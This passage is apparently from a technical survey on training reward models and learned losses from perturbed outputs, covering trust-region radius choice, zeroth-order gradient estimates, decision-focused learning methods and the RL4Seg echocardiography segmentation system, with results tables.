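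The network that followed the classifier usually gave better results. On a dataset of five million particle-physics events, the misclassification rate was 46% with the frozen network and 20% with the one that followed the classifier. On the smaller IJCNN dataset, the rates were 10.5% and 1.5%. But over nine datasets, the frozen network had the best average rank on one of the seven measures, the area under the ROC curve, which scores how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. The frozen network had also never been trained on predictions for the dataset being tested, so some of the benefit may come from fitting to the right dataset rather than from following the classifier as it changes. Grabocka and colleagues did not add perturbations, so the labelled outputs varied only because the classifier was given different examples.

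### Matching the radius to the step

The labels cover outputs within about one radius of the current one. A longer move relies on extrapolation, even with a newly fitted reward model. In the quadratic example, where the labels run from 0 to 0.4, even the first step of the successful run lands outside that range, at 0.6. This did no harm because the true reward curves gently. A cap of 0.2 on each move would give the sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, which takes one extra round. The line overstates the gain from a move of length s by s², so the cap limits this error to 0.04 per round.

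Engineers call this kind of region a *trust region*. It moves with the current policy, so the policy can change a lot in total, whereas the standard KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

A larger radius would allow longer steps and make the fit less sensitive to noise. Suppose each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the developers collect 100 labels per round. At a = 0.9, the true slope is 0.2. If the labels extend 0.2 to either side, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.087 and has the wrong sign about 1% of the time. If they extend only 0.02 to either side, the standard error is 0.87 and the slope has the wrong sign about 41% of the time. Making the narrow range as reliable as the wide one would take 100 times as many labels.

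But a radius that is too large blurs the reward. The quadratic is unusual in that a line fitted to symmetric perturbations has the right slope at any radius. For most other functions the slope will be off. If c is the reward's third derivative (how fast its curvature changes) and the perturbations are Gaussian, the slope is off by about cσ²/2. Label noise with standard deviation τ adds a variance of τ²/(Nσ²). The expected squared error of the slope is therefore about

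c²σ⁴/4 + τ²/(Nσ²),

which is smallest when σ⁶ = 2τ²/(Nc²). With c = 1, τ = 0.1 and N = 100, the best radius is about 0.24. It shrinks very slowly as labels accumulate, and halving it takes 64 times as many.

Developers rarely know c, so they tend to choose the radius by trial. Shirobokov and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.2 worked in all their experiments except one, which needed 0.5. They warn that the optimisation can diverge if the radius is too large or too small. For a deterministic simulator, they suggest making the radius proportional to the step size. For a noisy one, they suggest making it large enough that the difference in output between opposite edges of the neighbourhood exceeds the noise.

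Large perturbations can also produce impossible outputs. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, altered recorded driving paths by various amounts and calculated how often the results respected limits on speed and acceleration. The share was 97% at the smallest scale and 85% at a scale 20 times larger. Paths that a car cannot drive use up labels without showing much about the paths it might take.

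In *ZeroGrads*, the steps are much shorter than the radius. For the wicker task, the radius is 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.001. Fischer and Ritschel use the Adam optimiser, which typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate per step, so the scene needs at least about 330 iterations to move by one radius. At two renderings per iteration, the network has by then received about 660 labels, which helps to explain how two labels per step can be enough. Across their tasks, the learning rate ranges from about a twelfth of the radius to 1/2,500 of it.

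If steps are this short, refitting after every one may be wasteful. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli et al., 2024) trains a controller to decide when refitting is worthwhile, on problems such as placing a radio antenna indoors and designing a magnetic shield for a physics experiment. Three small networks are fitted to the same simulations, and if their predictions for the current design differ, those predictions are probably unreliable. The controller receives the size of this difference, the design, the number of steps so far and the number of simulation batches used. It loses a point for every new batch. In one version, it also sets the radius.

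On new problems of the same kind, the trained controller needed up to ten times fewer batches than earlier methods, with each batch containing 10,000 to 100,000 simulations. However, training the controller takes many optimisation runs, so it is worthwhile only for people who solve similar problems repeatedly. Disagreement is also an imperfect warning, since all three networks can share an error without disagreeing.

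### Using the labels without a reward model

An obvious objection is that the reward model may be unnecessary. If the developers are already paying for true rewards around the current output, they could calculate from those rewards which way to move. Methods that do this are called *zeroth-order* because they use only values of the reward and never its gradient. The basic estimate of the slope is

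g = (1 / (Nσ²)) · Σⱼ (h(bⱼ) − h(a)) · (bⱼ − a).

The policy moves towards perturbations that scored better than the current output and away from those that scored worse. In the quadratic example, the labels at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is exactly 1.6, the same as the slope of the fitted line.

The two estimates agree because the least-squares slope uses the same products, though it measures rewards from their average instead of from h(a) and divides by the actual spread of the perturbations instead of σ². The objection is right if the developers fit a line, use it for one step and throw it away, because they have then carried out a zeroth-order method with extra work.

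*DriveAnchor* applies the direct approach to a policy network that produces candidate paths for a car, each with 80 points over eight seconds. The reward is the number of the first point at which the path hits a fixed obstacle or the edge of the road, or 81 if it never does. For each path, Yan and colleagues find the 16 most similar paths in a library of recorded driving and make 16 altered versions of the current path, each shifted towards or away from one of them. They check the altered paths and the original for collisions, which makes 17 reward queries. They use the differences in reward to calculate which way the path should shift, then adjust the network's weights to shift it that way.

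The collision reward changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. But because the perturbations have random Gaussian lengths, the estimate averages to the slope of a smoothed reward, much as in *ZeroGrads*. The choice of radius again trades variance against bias. Yan and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate is at most B²/(Nσ²), where B is the largest possible difference in reward. They also bound the bias by a constant times σ², but only for smooth rewards, and the collision reward is not smooth.

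On 10,000 test scenes, the share of candidate paths with a collision fell from 56.5% to 7.2%. The pass rate for complete drives rose only from 44.8% to 45.8% in 21,082 internal test cases, perhaps because a later stage of the planner already rejects paths that would collide. Training with four perturbations per path left 56.8% of the candidates colliding, no better than before, while training with eight reduced this to 7.7%. Using more perturbations also changed their directions and typical size, so the improvement isn't purely due to having more labels.

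The policy had no reward model to exploit, but it could still exploit flaws in the collision check, which ignores moving cars. The direct approach also uses a lot of labels. In a separate test on public data, Yan and colleagues trained on 4,608 scenes, with four paths per scene, 17 checks per path and two passes through the data, for a total of about 627,000 checks. A computer can easily do that many geometric checks, but an expert who spent a minute on each would need about five working years.

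### When a fitted model is worth the cost

A fitted model becomes more useful than the direct estimate when it can draw on labels from earlier rounds. The number of earlier labels that remain useful depends on the step length. Suppose each round's labels extend one radius to either side of the current output and the policy keeps moving in one direction. If each step is a tenth of the radius, the labels from all rounds still within range add up to about ten rounds' worth. If each step is a full radius, they add up to one and a half. Short steps therefore need fewer new labels than the number of rounds suggests.

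Reuse also makes the updates steadier. Fischer and Ritschel found that the size of the gradient fluctuated orders of magnitude less during training with their network than with two methods that estimate the gradient from scratch at every step. They point out that this doesn't show that the gradient is correct. A network that never responded to new labels would have the steadiest gradient. The more convincing evidence is that their method also reached better solutions with the same number of evaluations.

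Shirobokov and colleagues found that when all D settings of a simulator affected the result, their method needed a number of samples roughly proportional to D, as measuring the slope in each direction does. Their method had an advantage when only a few combinations of settings mattered, because a neural network can pick out those combinations from fewer than D samples and ignore the rest. The network can also represent curved surfaces, which a single slope cannot. This may be why the network did much better than the quadratic function in *ZeroGrads*, although the quadratic did well enough on simple tasks.

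A direct estimate also applies only to the output that the developers perturbed. *DriveAnchor* has to repeat its 17 checks for every path in every scene. A reward model fitted across many inputs can score outputs for a new input without new labels, if what it learned generalises to that input. For paths, pictures and other outputs made of continuous numbers, it also supplies a gradient that shows how to change each number. Text has no such gradient in any simple sense, because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. For text, the main benefit is that the reward model can score the many samples that PPO or GRPO needs with little computation.

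Some labels are impossible to collect in the quantity that direct methods need. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025) consider a robot that needs to compare several possible movements from the same starting position. A simulator can return to that position as often as necessary, but a real robot usually can't, so they train a reward model to predict a movement's reward before the robot carries it out.

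Their method uses perturbations to train the policy rather than to collect labels. The robot carries out only the policy's unaltered movements, and the results serve as labels for the reward model. The developers then perturb the policy's movements, score the altered versions with the reward model and train the policy towards those that score well. If the policy finds movements that the reward model overrates, the policy's true reward on a set of test situations stops improving. This triggers a new round of data collection, in which the robot runs the current policy and so provides labels for the overrated movements.

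Pfrommer and colleagues compared this with a version that has no reward model, in which the simulated robot carries out the perturbed movements and the policy learns to imitate those with high true rewards. On all six reward functions they tried, the version with the reward model did better for the same number of training movements. Its costs were generally 50% to 85% lower than those of a policy that only imitated the original demonstrations. Perturbations helped it to find behaviour that the demonstrations lacked. The demonstrator never braked at the target, but the policy learned to stop there when the perturbations were large. When there were none, it still arrived with some speed.

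All these experiments used a simple simulated vehicle. The two versions also differ in how they weight good movements against bad ones, so the reward model may not explain all of the difference in their results. The count of training movements leaves out the test runs used to decide when to collect more data. On a real robot, those runs would take as much robot time as any others, and the method repeats them after every pass through the training data.

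## Where to centre the perturbations and what shape to give them

The basic procedure perturbs the policy's current output, but early in training that output may be close to random. The developers need a policy to generate realistic outputs for the reward model, and they need a reward model to train the policy. They can get outputs to label in four main ways:

- add noise to the correct answer, if they know it
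- add noise to the policy's current prediction, and do so again as it changes
- train a similar policy on an ordinary loss and save its outputs along the way
- generate outputs of every quality, from perfect to useless, in roughly equal numbers.

Much of the research on this choice comes from *decision-focused learning*, which trains a model to make predictions that lead to good decisions. For example, an advertiser predicts how often ten users will click an advert on each of five websites, and a solver picks the two best websites. The predictor is the policy, its predictions ŷ are the output, and the true reward is how good the resulting decision is given the true values y. Computing this reward requires running the solver, which can be slow. The reward also has no useful gradient, because most small changes to a prediction leave the decision unchanged. Researchers therefore fit a *learned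 loss*, which is a reward model with its sign reversed.

### Noise around the true label

In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) draw K noisy copies of each training example's true label, y + αε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α sets its size. They run the solver on each copy and record how much worse the decision is than the best one. Then they fit a separate loss to each example by least squares, and call the results *locally optimised decision losses* (LODLs). They assume that the trained policy's predictions will be close to the true labels, so the loss only has to be accurate there.

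The simplest of these losses is a weighted squared error, Σ wᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)². A prediction gets a large weight if errors in it tend to change the decision. A quadratic version adds the products (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)(ŷⱼ − yⱼ), so it can penalise errors that occur together. "Directed" versions use separate weights for overestimates and underestimates. All these formulas have their minimum at the true label, which guards against the worst failures. A free-form neural network's minimum may be elsewhere, and on a share-choosing task such a network led to worse decisions than random predictions did.

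On the advertising task, a policy trained on ordinary squared error reached a decision quality of 0.48, on a scale where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The quadratic LODL raised this to 0.93, and a loss that experts designed by hand reached 0.85.

The shape of the noise also mattered, though results varied a lot between runs. With the quadratic loss, perturbing all the predictions at once gave a decision quality of 0.92, and perturbing one at a time gave 0.77. This makes sense because the product terms are zero unless at least two predictions are wrong. The neural network did best with two predictions perturbed at a time.

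Shah and colleagues also checked whether a loss that was accurate near the true labels produced a good policy. For each type of loss, they measured its average error in two places, around the true labels and on the predictions of the policy trained with it:

| Type of loss | Error near true labels (×100) | Error on the policy's predictions (×100) | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
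| Directed quadratic | 1.06 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| Weighted squared error | 1.04 | 4.48 | 0.58 |
| Directed weighted squared error | 0.92 | 5.58 | 0.50 |

Of the five losses, the one with the smallest error near the true labels produced the worst policy. Lower error on the policy's own predictions went with a better policy across all five. This is only a correlation across five losses, and each policy made different predictions, so a poor policy may partly cause the large error as well as result from it. Developers also can't measure this error until they have trained the policy.

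### A policy that cannot reach the labels

The assumption that predictions will land near the labels fails if the policy is too simple to fit them. Shah, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Leaving the Nest*, demonstrate this with a problem called Cubic Top-K. There are 50 items, each with a feature x drawn at random between −1 and 1. In the hard version, an item's true value is

y = 10x³ − 7.5x.

The policy predicts each item's value from x, and the solver takes the item with the highest prediction. The policy has to be a straight line, ŷ = mx + c.

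The true curve rises from −2.5 at x = −1 to a peak of 2.5 at x = −0.5, falls to −2.5 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 2.5 at x = 1. It is flat around −0.5 but very steep at 1. The largest of 50 random features is typically about 0.04 short of 1, which puts that item's value about 0.8 below the maximum. The best item is therefore almost always one near −0.5.

A straight line can't peak at −0.5. If it slopes upwards, the solver takes the item nearest x = 1, which is worth about 1.7 on average and scores about 0.69 on the scale from random to perfect. If it slopes downwards, the solver takes the item nearest x = −1, which is worth about −1.7 and scores about −0.69. Success therefore depends entirely on the sign of the slope, and ordinary least squares gets the sign wrong, with a slope of −1.5.

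Zero-mean noise around the true labels doesn't help. Many items near −0.5 have values close to the maximum, so one of them usually still has the highest value after noise is added. The labels mostly reflect what happens when the solver confuses these items with others, and the learned loss mainly rewards predicting these items accurately. A line that fits them well is worse than the ordinary one. For example, the best-fitting line through the peak at −0.5 has a slope of −3, so the solver still picks one of the worst items.

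*Model-based sampling* trains models of the same kind as the policy on squared error and uses their predictions, saved at regular intervals during training, as candidates. In Cubic Top-K, every candidate is then a straight line. The solver's choice is about 0.8 worse than the best item if the line slopes upwards and about 4.2 worse if it slopes downwards, so the labels distinguish the two choices open to the policy.

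The candidates need to include both kinds of line. Squared error pulls the slope towards −1.5, so a model that converged quickly would produce almost only downward slopes. This may be one reason Shah and colleagues got the best results with a high learning rate and several models, which made the candidates more varied.

Their full method also predicts the weights of each loss from the items' features, so that examples can share information. These are its average scores and those of three alternatives:

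| Training method | Hard Cubic Top-K | Cubic Top-K | Advertising | Choosing shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.65 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Noise around labels, 32 samples per example | −0.68 | −0.38 | 0.84 | 0.146 |
| Noise around labels, 2,048 samples | −0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.154 |
| Full method with model-based sampling, 32 samples | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.153 |

On the hard version, using 64 times as many labels around the wrong centre made no difference. The full method reached the highest score possible for a straight line, while the best competitor, a hand-designed loss, scored 0.24.

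The table doesn't separate the effect of the new sampling from that of the other change, but a further test on the easier version does. In that version, the value is 10x³ − 6.5x, so the right-hand end is clearly the higher peak. With 32 samples per example, noise around the labels gave negative scores for all four types of loss. Changing only the sampling raised the scores to between 0.77 and 0.96. Keeping the noise around the labels but using 2,048 samples fixed this for only one of the four.

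The advantage was less consistent on tasks where the policy's predictions could get close to the labels. On the advertising task, changing only the sampling improved three of the four types of loss and made the fourth worse. On the shares task, it made little difference or made results worse, perhaps because the test data came from a later period than the training data. Shah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why model-based sampling sometimes helps when the predictions are already close to the labels.

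On the advertising task, generating the candidates took less than half a second with either source, whereas labelling them took about 200 seconds for 32 samples per example and about 10,400 seconds for 2,048.

### Samples across the whole range of quality

Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, had already compared sources of training data, using a detector that draws a rotated box around each word in a photograph. The metric is the area where this box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. This is hard to differentiate for rotated boxes, so they trained a network to predict it and used the network to improve a detector they had already trained, updating the two in turn.

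One version of the network learned from correct boxes that they had shifted, resized and rotated by varying amounts, to cover the metric's whole range. Another learned from the detector's own boxes, and a third from both. The F₁ score combines the share of words that the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right:

| Training data for the network | Detector's F₁ score |
|---|---|
| None (detector before tuning) | 77.37% |
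| Altered boxes across the whole range | 74.81% |
| The detector's own boxes | 77.98% |
| Both | 80.66% |

The network trained only on altered boxes was about ten times less accurate on the detector's boxes than the other two networks, and it made the detector worse. The network trained only on the detector's boxes was accurate but barely improved the detector. In a second task, reading the words, a network trained only on the reading model's own outputs was also accurate but didn't improve that model at all.

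A reward model can be accurate on the policy's outputs and still have the wrong slope. In the quadratic example, if every label were for an output of exactly 0.2, any line through that point would fit perfectly, whether it sloped up or down. Determining the slope requires labels for outputs that vary around the policy's own, and the altered boxes may have provided that variation. Patel and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the network overfitted to the detector's outputs. But they didn't test this directly, because they judged the slopes only by whether the detector improved.

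### Fitting the order instead of the values

All the methods above train the reward model to match the true reward's values. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, argue that this is unnecessarily strict, because a loss only has to rank better outputs ahead of worse ones. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 would rank them correctly despite being far from the true values, while scores of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.9 would be much closer but put the first two in the wrong order.

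They therefore train the network to maximise Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = Cov(rank of scores, rank of true rewards) / (SD of score ranks × SD of reward ranks),

which is 1 when the two orders agree completely. (For a loss, where lower is better, the target is −1.) Ranks change in jumps, so they use a smooth approximation. The order also says nothing about how steep the scores should be, so they add a penalty that keeps the size of the gradient close to 1, as Patel and colleagues had done. Their training data mix random outputs with the outputs of partly trained networks. They fit the loss once and then freeze it.

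A small synthetic test used a random network as the metric and compared a surrogate fitted to its values with one fitted to their order. Optimising against the first surrogate made the true metric worse, while optimising against the second improved it. The first surrogate had large errors to begin with, so the test doesn't show that a close fit can be harmful.

The effects on real images are smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average accuracy was 94.32% with cross-entropy loss, 94.11% after adding the surrogate fitted to values and 94.57% after adding the one fitted to order. The 0.21-point drop with the surrogate fitted to values is smaller than the variation between runs, and that surrogate beat cross-entropy on the related CIFAR-100. The surrogate fitted to order did best on both datasets.

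Fitting the order doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Networks trained on the ranking loss alone gained accuracy quickly, then stalled or got worse. On CIFAR-10 they finished at 93.82%, below networks trained on cross-entropy, and the same happened on the much larger ImageNet. The gains came from combining the ranking loss with cross-entropy.

Most language-model reward models already learn from comparisons. Ranking outputs correctly is enough for best-of-N, but Shang and colleagues showed that it doesn't stop policy-gradient training from getting stuck.

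### Following the current prediction

Later studies in decision-focused learning have moved further from the true label. *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2024) gives two practical reasons: finding the right amount of noise takes repeated trials, and the true label is sometimes unknown. In the paper's stock-ordering task, the policy predicts a probability for each level of demand, but the data contain only the demand that occurred, so there is no true distribution to add noise to.

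Jeon and colleagues use model-based sampling with a more flexible loss. They compared their method with the full method from *Leaving the Nest* and with *Landscape Surrogate* (2023), which trains the loss and the policy in turn so that the loss follows the current predictions. On their scale, 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the worst. For stock ordering, training on prediction accuracy alone scored 0.242, sampling with noise around the labels 0.378, *Leaving the Nest* about 0.37, *Landscape Surrogate* 0.182 and their own method 0.174. Their method and *Leaving the Nest* use much the same sampling, so the gap between them is probably because their loss was flexible enough for this task and the other wasn't. On a shares task, *Landscape Surrogate* scored 0.246, worse than the 0.189 from training on accuracy alone. They leave the choice of samples as an open problem.

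Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, add Gaussian noise to the current prediction, but only when they need a new label. Each training example has its own *Gaussian process*, a model that gives a predicted loss and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty at the current prediction is below a threshold, they use the predicted loss. Otherwise they perturb the prediction, run the solver, store the result and update the policy with a direct zeroth-order estimate. They begin by spreading a few samples across the whole space of predictions.

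They reuse old results by giving each stored output b the weight

φ(b; ŷ, σ) / q(b),

where φ is the probability density of drawing b by perturbing the current prediction ŷ, and q is the average density of the distributions that produced the stored outputs. An old label therefore counts for more if today's perturbations would be likely to produce the same output. They report fewer solver runs and decisions about as good as those from other leading methods. This doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the choice of centre, since the uncertainty check and the reuse of labels also contribute.

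*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) describes losses that use a growing pool of decisions instead of perturbed predictions. Each step adds the decision that the current prediction leads to and the best decision for the target costs, so the pool includes the policy's actual mistakes. One of the losses is a learning-to-rank loss.

### Choosing the shape and the radius

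*Isotropic* noise has the same size in every direction, and policies rarely make mistakes like that. In Cubic Top-K, the policy outputs 50 predictions, but it is a straight line, so it can adjust only a slope and an intercept. On average, only 4% (2/50) of the squared length of isotropic noise lies in directions the policy can move.

The advertising task has a similar problem. The decision depends mostly on the total clicks for each website, and the policy predicts all ten users' clicks from the same features, so its errors tend to be in the same direction. If each prediction has an error of typical size σ, a shared error changes the total by 10σ, but independent errors partly cancel and change it by only about 3.2σ. Independent noise would therefore rarely produce the mistakes the policy actually makes.

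Developers can get more realistic errors by perturbing the policy's weights or input, or by using partly trained versions of it, because a similar policy could produce the resulting outputs. These outputs may still leave out mistakes that the policy makes only later in training.

The direction of a perturbation also affects whether it changes the decision. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) points out that with a linear objective, doubling every predicted cost leaves the decision unchanged. The decision changes only when the prediction crosses a boundary between regions with different best decisions. Liu uses these boundaries to choose which inputs to label, but the distance to the nearest one also sets a minimum useful radius for perturbations. Suppose the policy predicts values of 3 and 2 for two items and the solver takes the higher. The nearest boundary is about 0.71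 away. If the noise on each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one perturbation in 5,000 changes the choice, and the rest get the same label. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% change it.

The radius also has to match how far the policy moves between refits. Developers who fit the loss once and freeze it therefore need labels along the policy's whole path, which is a good reason to use partly trained models. Those who refit often can estimate the radius by comparing the policy's outputs before and after the last round of training. This comparison also shows the directions in which the outputs tend to move.

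These two requirements can conflict. If the policy moves by 0.1 between refits and the nearest boundary is 0.7 away, perturbations of about 0.1 will almost all get the same label, however often the developers refit the reward model. A larger radius would give a mix of labels but would also blur the reward.

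## Perturbed masks as training data in heart ultrasound segmentation

Most of the methods so far could compute their labels by running a solver, a renderer or a collision check. In medical imaging, measuring the true reward usually requires a doctor. A segmentation network takes an ultrasound scan of the heart and assigns every pixel to the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber), the myocardium (the muscle around it) or the background. The result is a *mask*, and its true reward is how well it matches the heart in the scan. A network trained on one collection of scans often does worse on scans from other machines, and cardiologists would need a long time to outline the heart in thousands of new scans.

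*Domain Adaptation of Echocardiography Segmentation Via Reinforcement Learning* presents RL4Seg, which adapts a segmentation network to new scans without new outlines. RL4Seg treats masks that satisfy rules about heart shape as correct, perturbs them, and trains a reward network to find the resulting errors.

### The RL4Seg loop

The policy is a U-Net, a common type of network for medical images. It first learns from CAMUS, a public collection of scans from 500 patients with a cardiologist's outlines. Each round then goes as follows:

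1. The policy segments 2,500 of the 10,000 unlabelled target images.
2. Ten rules separate valid masks from invalid ones. Both structures must be present, each in one piece, with no holes in either and no gaps between them. The other three rules limit how much of the ventricle's border touches the background, how uneven the muscle's thickness is, and how wide the ventricle is compared with the muscle.
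3. An autoencoder warps each invalid mask to a nearby valid shape. The pixels that change count as errors in the original mask.
4. Small perturbations of the policy's weights, the input image or the mask itself turn each valid mask into several spoiled ones. The pixels that differ count as errors in the spoiled versions.
5. The reward network learns from these pairs. It takes an image and a mask and estimates, for every pixel, the probability that the mask is right there.
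6. PPO trains the policy, using this map as a separate reward for each pixel.

The next round uses new images. Four rounds take about five hours on one graphics card.

In step 6, a KL-type penalty subtracts 0.05 · (log π − log π₀) from the reward, where π₀ is the policy trained on CAMUS. This corresponds to β = 20 in the exponential tilt, so the penalty restrains the policy where the reward network gives two classes nearly the same reward for a pixel, but has little effect where the rewards clearly differ.

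PPO also receives the valid masks from step 2, with the maximum reward of 1 at every pixel. The policy therefore learns partly by imitating its own valid masks, without using the reward network.

### Labels from shape rules

The rules are based on *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, in which Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020) also present a way to correct invalid masks. Their autoencoder compresses a mask into 32 numbers, its *code*, and turns the code back into a mask. They trained it on experts' masks and generated 4 million codes that produce valid shapes. To correct an invalid mask, they move its code towards the nearest of these valid codes, using five steps of bisection to find roughly the shortest move that satisfies the rules.

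Neither the rules nor the correction uses the scan. A policy that drew the same well-formed heart on every scan would get a perfect validity score. The correction also takes the heart's position and orientation from the original mask, so it can fix a heart's shape but leave it in the wrong place.

The results of Painchaud and colleagues show that correcting invalid masks does not always make them more accurate. They measured accuracy with the *Dice score*, which is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. On CAMUS, the correction reduced a U-Net's invalid masks from 84 out of 2,000 to none, but the average Dice score rose only from 0.921 to 0.923. The score had little room to change because about 96% of the masks were already valid. On heart MRI scans, one weak method produced 572 invalid masks out of 1,076. The correction fixed all of them and removed the largest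 errors in the outlines, but the Dice score fell from 0.800 to 0.752.

Masks that pass the rules are a bigger problem for RL4Seg, because nothing corrects them. Suppose the policy draws a well-formed heart 10 pixels too far to the left. The mask passes, so step 4 treats it as the correct answer. If a perturbation then moves the heart 3 pixels to the right, closer to its true position, the label marks the changed pixels as errors. The label measures only how far the altered mask is from the policy's original, whereas the basic procedure gives each altered output its own true reward.

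The reward network may still learn the right position if the policy's mistakes vary from scan to scan, because they would partly average out over thousands of images. But if the policy makes the same mistake every time, the reward network will learn to score it highly.

### Results on still images

Two experts checked the outlines for the test set of 220 subjects from the target collection. The first five rows below are averages over three training runs. The last row compares a cardiologist's outlines with the same cardiologist's earlier ones on CAMUS. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the predicted outline and the correct one.

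| Method | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Valid masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on CAMUS only | 91.8% | 8.2 mm | 91.5% |
| nnU-Net trained on CAMUS only | 92.8% | 7.1 mm | 95.0% |
| UDAS | 92.2% | 7.3 mm | 95.9% |
| TS-IT | 92.0% | 7.1 mm | not measured |
| RL4Seg | 93.3% | 5.3 mm | 98.9% |
| Same expert twice | 94.9% | 4.6 mm | 100% |

UDAS and TS-IT adapt a network by training it on predictions for the new images. nnU-Net is a U-Net that configures itself to suit the data.

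The validity score uses the same ten rules that generated the training labels, so it is a poor test of whether those labels were good. The other two measures come from the experts' outlines, and both improved. This is good evidence that four rounds of training did not cause over-optimisation on average, although it doesn't rule out a decline if training had continued. The Dice gain is fairly small, and nnU-Net achieved two-thirds of it without seeing any target images.

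The reward network can also warn of errors, because it maps which parts of a mask are probably wrong. *Domain Adaptation of Echocardiography Segmentation Via Reinforcement Learning* compares the network's calibration error on the test set with that of four standard uncertainty estimation methods, including ensembles of networks and repeated predictions on altered images. The reward network had the lowest error, but it may have had an advantage, since the paper mentions rescaling the network's probabilities on a validation set and does not mention doing the same for the other methods. The low average error could also hide serious mistakes in small regions, because most pixels in a scan are easy to classify.

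### What each perturbation contributes

The three kinds of perturbation produce different mistakes. Changing the scan's brightness and contrast mimics a scan from another machine, and adding noise to the weights mimics a slightly different network. Altering the mask directly gives the developers full control over the error but may make it less realistic.

Painchaud and colleagues had already tried something close to the third kind. They added noise to the codes of valid hearts to make 10,000 pairs of good and bad shapes, then trained an autoencoder to repair the bad ones. Compared with their ordinary autoencoder, this nearly halved the number of invalid masks remaining on MRI scans. On ultrasound it made little difference, and for some segmentation methods it left slightly more invalid masks. This may be because the artificial mistakes used in training didn't resemble the ones those methods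 made.

The supplement to the RL4Seg paper tests different sources of data for the reward network:

| Source of reward data | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Valid masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected masks only | 92.1% | 6.3 mm | 94.8% |
| Altered images only | 92.2% | 6.1 mm | 98.6% |
| Noisy weights only | 91.5% | 6.8 mm | 90.0% |
| Altered images and noisy weights | 93.0% | 5.8 mm | 98.2% |
| Corrected masks and noisy weights | 92.7% | 6.0 mm | 98.4% |
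| Corrected masks and altered images | 92.1% | 6.0 mm | 98.9% |
| All three | 93.3% | 5.3 mm | 98.9% |

The first row is the closest to a run without perturbations. Its Dice score is only 0.3 points above the original U-Net's, and adding altered images and noisy weights raises it by 1.2 points. Using these two perturbations without any corrected masks also gives 93.0%. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from the perturbations.

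Used alone, noisy weights gave slightly worse Dice and validity scores than no adaptation, but adding them to any of the other combinations raised the Dice score by 0.6 to 1.2 points. They may provide variety that is useful only when the reward network has other examples to learn from. The table gives no spread between runs, and the original U-Net's Dice score varied by about 0.2 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Using more sources may also have produced more training pairs, in which case some of the benefit comes from having more data.

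The ablation supports using perturbed masks, but it has no row for direct alterations of the mask, so their contribution is unknown. It also has no run in which the reward network stays fixed after the first round, so it doesn't test whether the perturbations need to be updated as the policy changes.

### RL4Seg3D and the limits of valid shapes

*Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Spatio-Temporal Echocardiography Segmentation* (Judge, Duchateau and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to video under the name RL4Seg3D. Its policy segments four consecutive frames at a time. It starts from 579 annotated videos from a hospital in Lyon and adapts to 31,053 unlabelled videos from 357 outpatient centres in the United States. An expert annotated 128 target videos for testing. Training runs for two or three rounds and doubles the amount of target data each time. The perturbations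 now affect only the weights and the input video.

A video also has to pass rules about motion. These come from Painchaud, Duchateau and colleagues (2021), in *Echocardiography Segmentation with Enforced Temporal Consistency*, who track attributes such as the ventricle's area, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If s_t is the value in frame t, they flag the frame when

|s_{t+1} + s_{t−1} − 2s_t|

exceeds a threshold. If the area goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and back to 0.52, for example, the result is 0.18. Their autoencoder has separate numbers for these attributes, so they can smooth each one over time, changing it as little as possible, and then rebuild the masks. RL4Seg3D uses this autoencoder to correct invalid videos.

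Judge and colleagues also added a second reward network, because the shape rules don't test whether a mask lines up with the scan. This network checks for errors at the two points where the mitral valve joins the heart wall. They trained it on 777 masks in which people had verified these points, and then froze it. At each pixel the policy receives the lower of the two rewards. Another penalty reduces the reward around doubtful pixels in frames with implausible motion, and the coefficient of the KL-type penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.015.

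In the results, a valve error is a frame in which at least one of the two points is more than 7.5 mm from its true position:

| Method | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Valid shapes | Valid motion | Valve errors per heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net, no adaptation | 92.2% | 8.9 mm | 27.3% | 23.4% | 5.4 |
| nnU-Net, no adaptation | 93.8% | 7.8 mm | 48.4% | 46.9% | 0.6 |
| Original RL4Seg | 93.2% | 5.7 mm | 84.4% | 58.6% | 2.5 |
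| RL4Seg3D, shape reward only | 93.5% | 5.7 mm | 98.4% | 78.1% | 4.6 |
| With valve reward | 94.2% | 4.9 mm | 96.9% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| With valve reward and motion penalty | 94.0% | 5.0 mm | 97.7% | 88.3% | 1.2 |

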